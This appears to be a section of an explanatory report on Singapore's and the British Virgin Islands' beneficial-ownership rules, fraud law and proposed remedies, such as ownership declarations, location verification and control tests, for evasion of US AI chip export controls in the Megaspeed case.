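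Singapore already collects information about hidden owners. Since 2017 most companies have had to keep a register of their controllers, and since 2020 they have had to file its contents with ACRA, the company registry. A controller is anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove the majority of the board, or has "significant influence or control" in some other way.

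The British Virgin Islands, where Huang Le Limited was incorporated, tightened its rules in January 2025 and now requires companies to file the names of their beneficial owners with the registrar. When Huang Le Limited owned Megaspeed in 2023, local agents kept that information in a private system that the islands' authorities could search.

| | Singapore | British Virgin Islands |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Anyone above 25%, or with significant influence or control | Anyone with 10% or more, or who controls the company by other means |
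| Who can see the names | Government agencies enforcing the law | The islands' authorities, which can share them with foreign investigators |
| What the public can see | Directors, shareholders and, since mid-2025, whether any of them is a nominee | Very little, though the government planned limited access for people with a "legitimate interest" |
| Penalties | Up to S$25,000 for failing to keep or file the register; up to S$50,000 and two years in prison for knowingly false filings | Fines, and removal of the company from the register |

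Singapore's government called Alice Huang a key controller of Megaspeed. Under these rules, if she had significant influence over the company in 2025, Megaspeed should have named her in its private register, even if she owned no shares. Officials could then have looked her up. The government has not said whether Megaspeed named her. If the company did not, it may have broken the Companies Act.

If Tan Yong Pong holds his shares for someone else, Megaspeed or Swiftdata should have told ACRA, and anyone who buys that company's profile should be able to see that he is a nominee, but not who he holds the shares for. None of the press accounts of the filings mentions a nominee label, but reporters may not have checked for one.

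These rules depend on companies telling the truth. Someone willing to hide a stake in a company that imports $4.6 billion of hardware is unlikely to be deterred by a S$25,000 fine, which is less than the price of a single chip. The prison term for a false filing is a better deterrent, but only for people within reach of Singapore's courts.

An accurate register would probably not list Alibaba either, unless Apex's contracts let it direct the business.

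### How Singapore punishes a false declaration

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", the Ministry of Home Affairs wrote in its November 2026 statement, but it does prosecute fraud. A Singapore company can therefore sell chips to a Chinese buyer in breach of American rules without committing a crime in Singapore, as long as it doesn't lie to anyone or break a local rule.

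The fraud law behind Singapore's inquiry into the servers' destination could also apply to lies about ownership. If a supplier asks a Singapore company to declare that it has no Chinese parent or undisclosed beneficial owner, and a director knowingly signs a false declaration to get the chips, prosecutors might have a case for fraud by false representation. The maximum sentence is 20 years, far more severe than any penalty in the rules on company registers.

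If Aivres or Nvidia never asked Megaspeed who ultimately owned Swiftdata, Megaspeed may never have made a false statement about it. Requiring a written ownership declaration is therefore valuable even if the supplier can't check it, because lying in it to an American company could be a crime in Singapore.

Evidence would still be hard to get, since Singapore's police have already struggled to obtain records from abroad. The US faces a similar limit, because it can stop suppliers from selling to someone in Shanghai much more easily than it can question that person.

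### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

The cheapest remedy is to check ownership and funding before the sale. A supplier could require every large buyer to name its beneficial owners and show where its money comes from, and to do so again whenever its owners change. Even a $1 million legal investigation of Megaspeed would have cost only about 0.02% of the value of its imports. The main problem is that an offshore investor can sign a false declaration that the supplier can't check. The source of the money is harder to hide than the ownership of shares, because somebody has to send the payment. In Megaspeed's case, Apex's name would have appeared on the first large transfer.

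Checks after the sale, which C4ADS recommends, are better at finding missing chips than hidden owners. These checks also need the host country's consent, or at least the company's. Singapore called the BIS visit in June 2025 "voluntary". A company that refuses a check risks losing future supplies but can keep the chips it already has. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also reported in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

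Location verification would let BIS check far more chips without sending anyone. A server in a known place sends a message to a chip, which sends back a signed reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so even at the speed of light a message takes at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can't be in Shanghai, though it could be in Johor. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install.

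Software that reports a chip's location could have settled much of the argument about the 45,000 or so Blackwell chips that Nvidia's staff apparently did not see in Megaspeed's data centres. It can't locate chips that are switched off in a warehouse, and a smuggler might disable it. But inspectors could use the serial numbers of the chips that failed to report to identify exactly which ones to ask for. The software would not show who owned the chips. If Alibaba were using a chip in Malaysia from Hangzhou, the software would correctly report that the chip was in Malaysia.

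#### A test of control

A test of control would deal most directly with hidden owners and powerful lenders. Britain already uses one for financial sanctions. It covers companies that a sanctioned person more than half owns, and companies whose affairs that person could be expected to direct, by whatever means, if they chose to. Restructuring the shares doesn't defeat such a test, so if Alice Huang ran Megaspeed after November 2023, the transfer to Swiftdata would not have changed the result.

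It is hard to tell where control ends. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the English Court of Appeal suggested that Britain's test, read literally, might mean that Vladimir Putin controls every company in Russia. Another judge soon took a narrower view, but a chip supplier can't wait for a court to rule on each sale.

BIS could use a more mechanical version, for example by presuming control when one customer has prepaid more than half the cost of a company's hardware. Apex's deposits would probably have met that test easily, but so might those of many legitimate customers. Companies that rent out AI chips often depend on one buyer. CoreWeave, a large American one, earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft but isn't generally regarded as a Microsoft subsidiary. Letting companies rebut the presumption by showing BIS their contracts would be fairer, though slower. Alibaba could try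 to split its deposits among several intermediaries, so BIS would need to count those deposits together.

#### Lost sales

Lost sales are a stronger argument against broad licensing than against any of these checks. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and that analysts fear tighter scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the remote-access rule could end the region's data-centre boom. The five-country licence requirement puts honest Singaporean and Malaysian companies through the same process as suspicious ones and gives their American competitors an advantage.

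Southeast Asian governments have reasons to cooperate anyway. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with the new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Cooperation may get around some jurisdictional problems, but local officials would still have to find the hidden owners themselves.

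For a company like Megaspeed, the most useful combination is probably the new test of who uses the chips and a signed declaration of the buyer's owners and funding before each large sale. The test covers Alibaba without requiring proof of who owns Megaspeed. The declaration gives prosecutors in Singapore a basis for a case if the buyer lied. Location checks would be worth adding to address diversion, which is a separate problem.

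### Chip-security measures in Congress

Congress has concentrated on where chips are and who uses them. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill the House passed in January 2026 would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, which would give the new rule a firmer legal basis. Neither bill would create a register of chip buyers' beneficial owners.

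Legislation would also be harder to give up in negotiations than a BIS rule. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule with a short notice during negotiations with China, and it could do the same to the remote-access rule. It could suspend an act of Congress that way only if Congress included a waiver.
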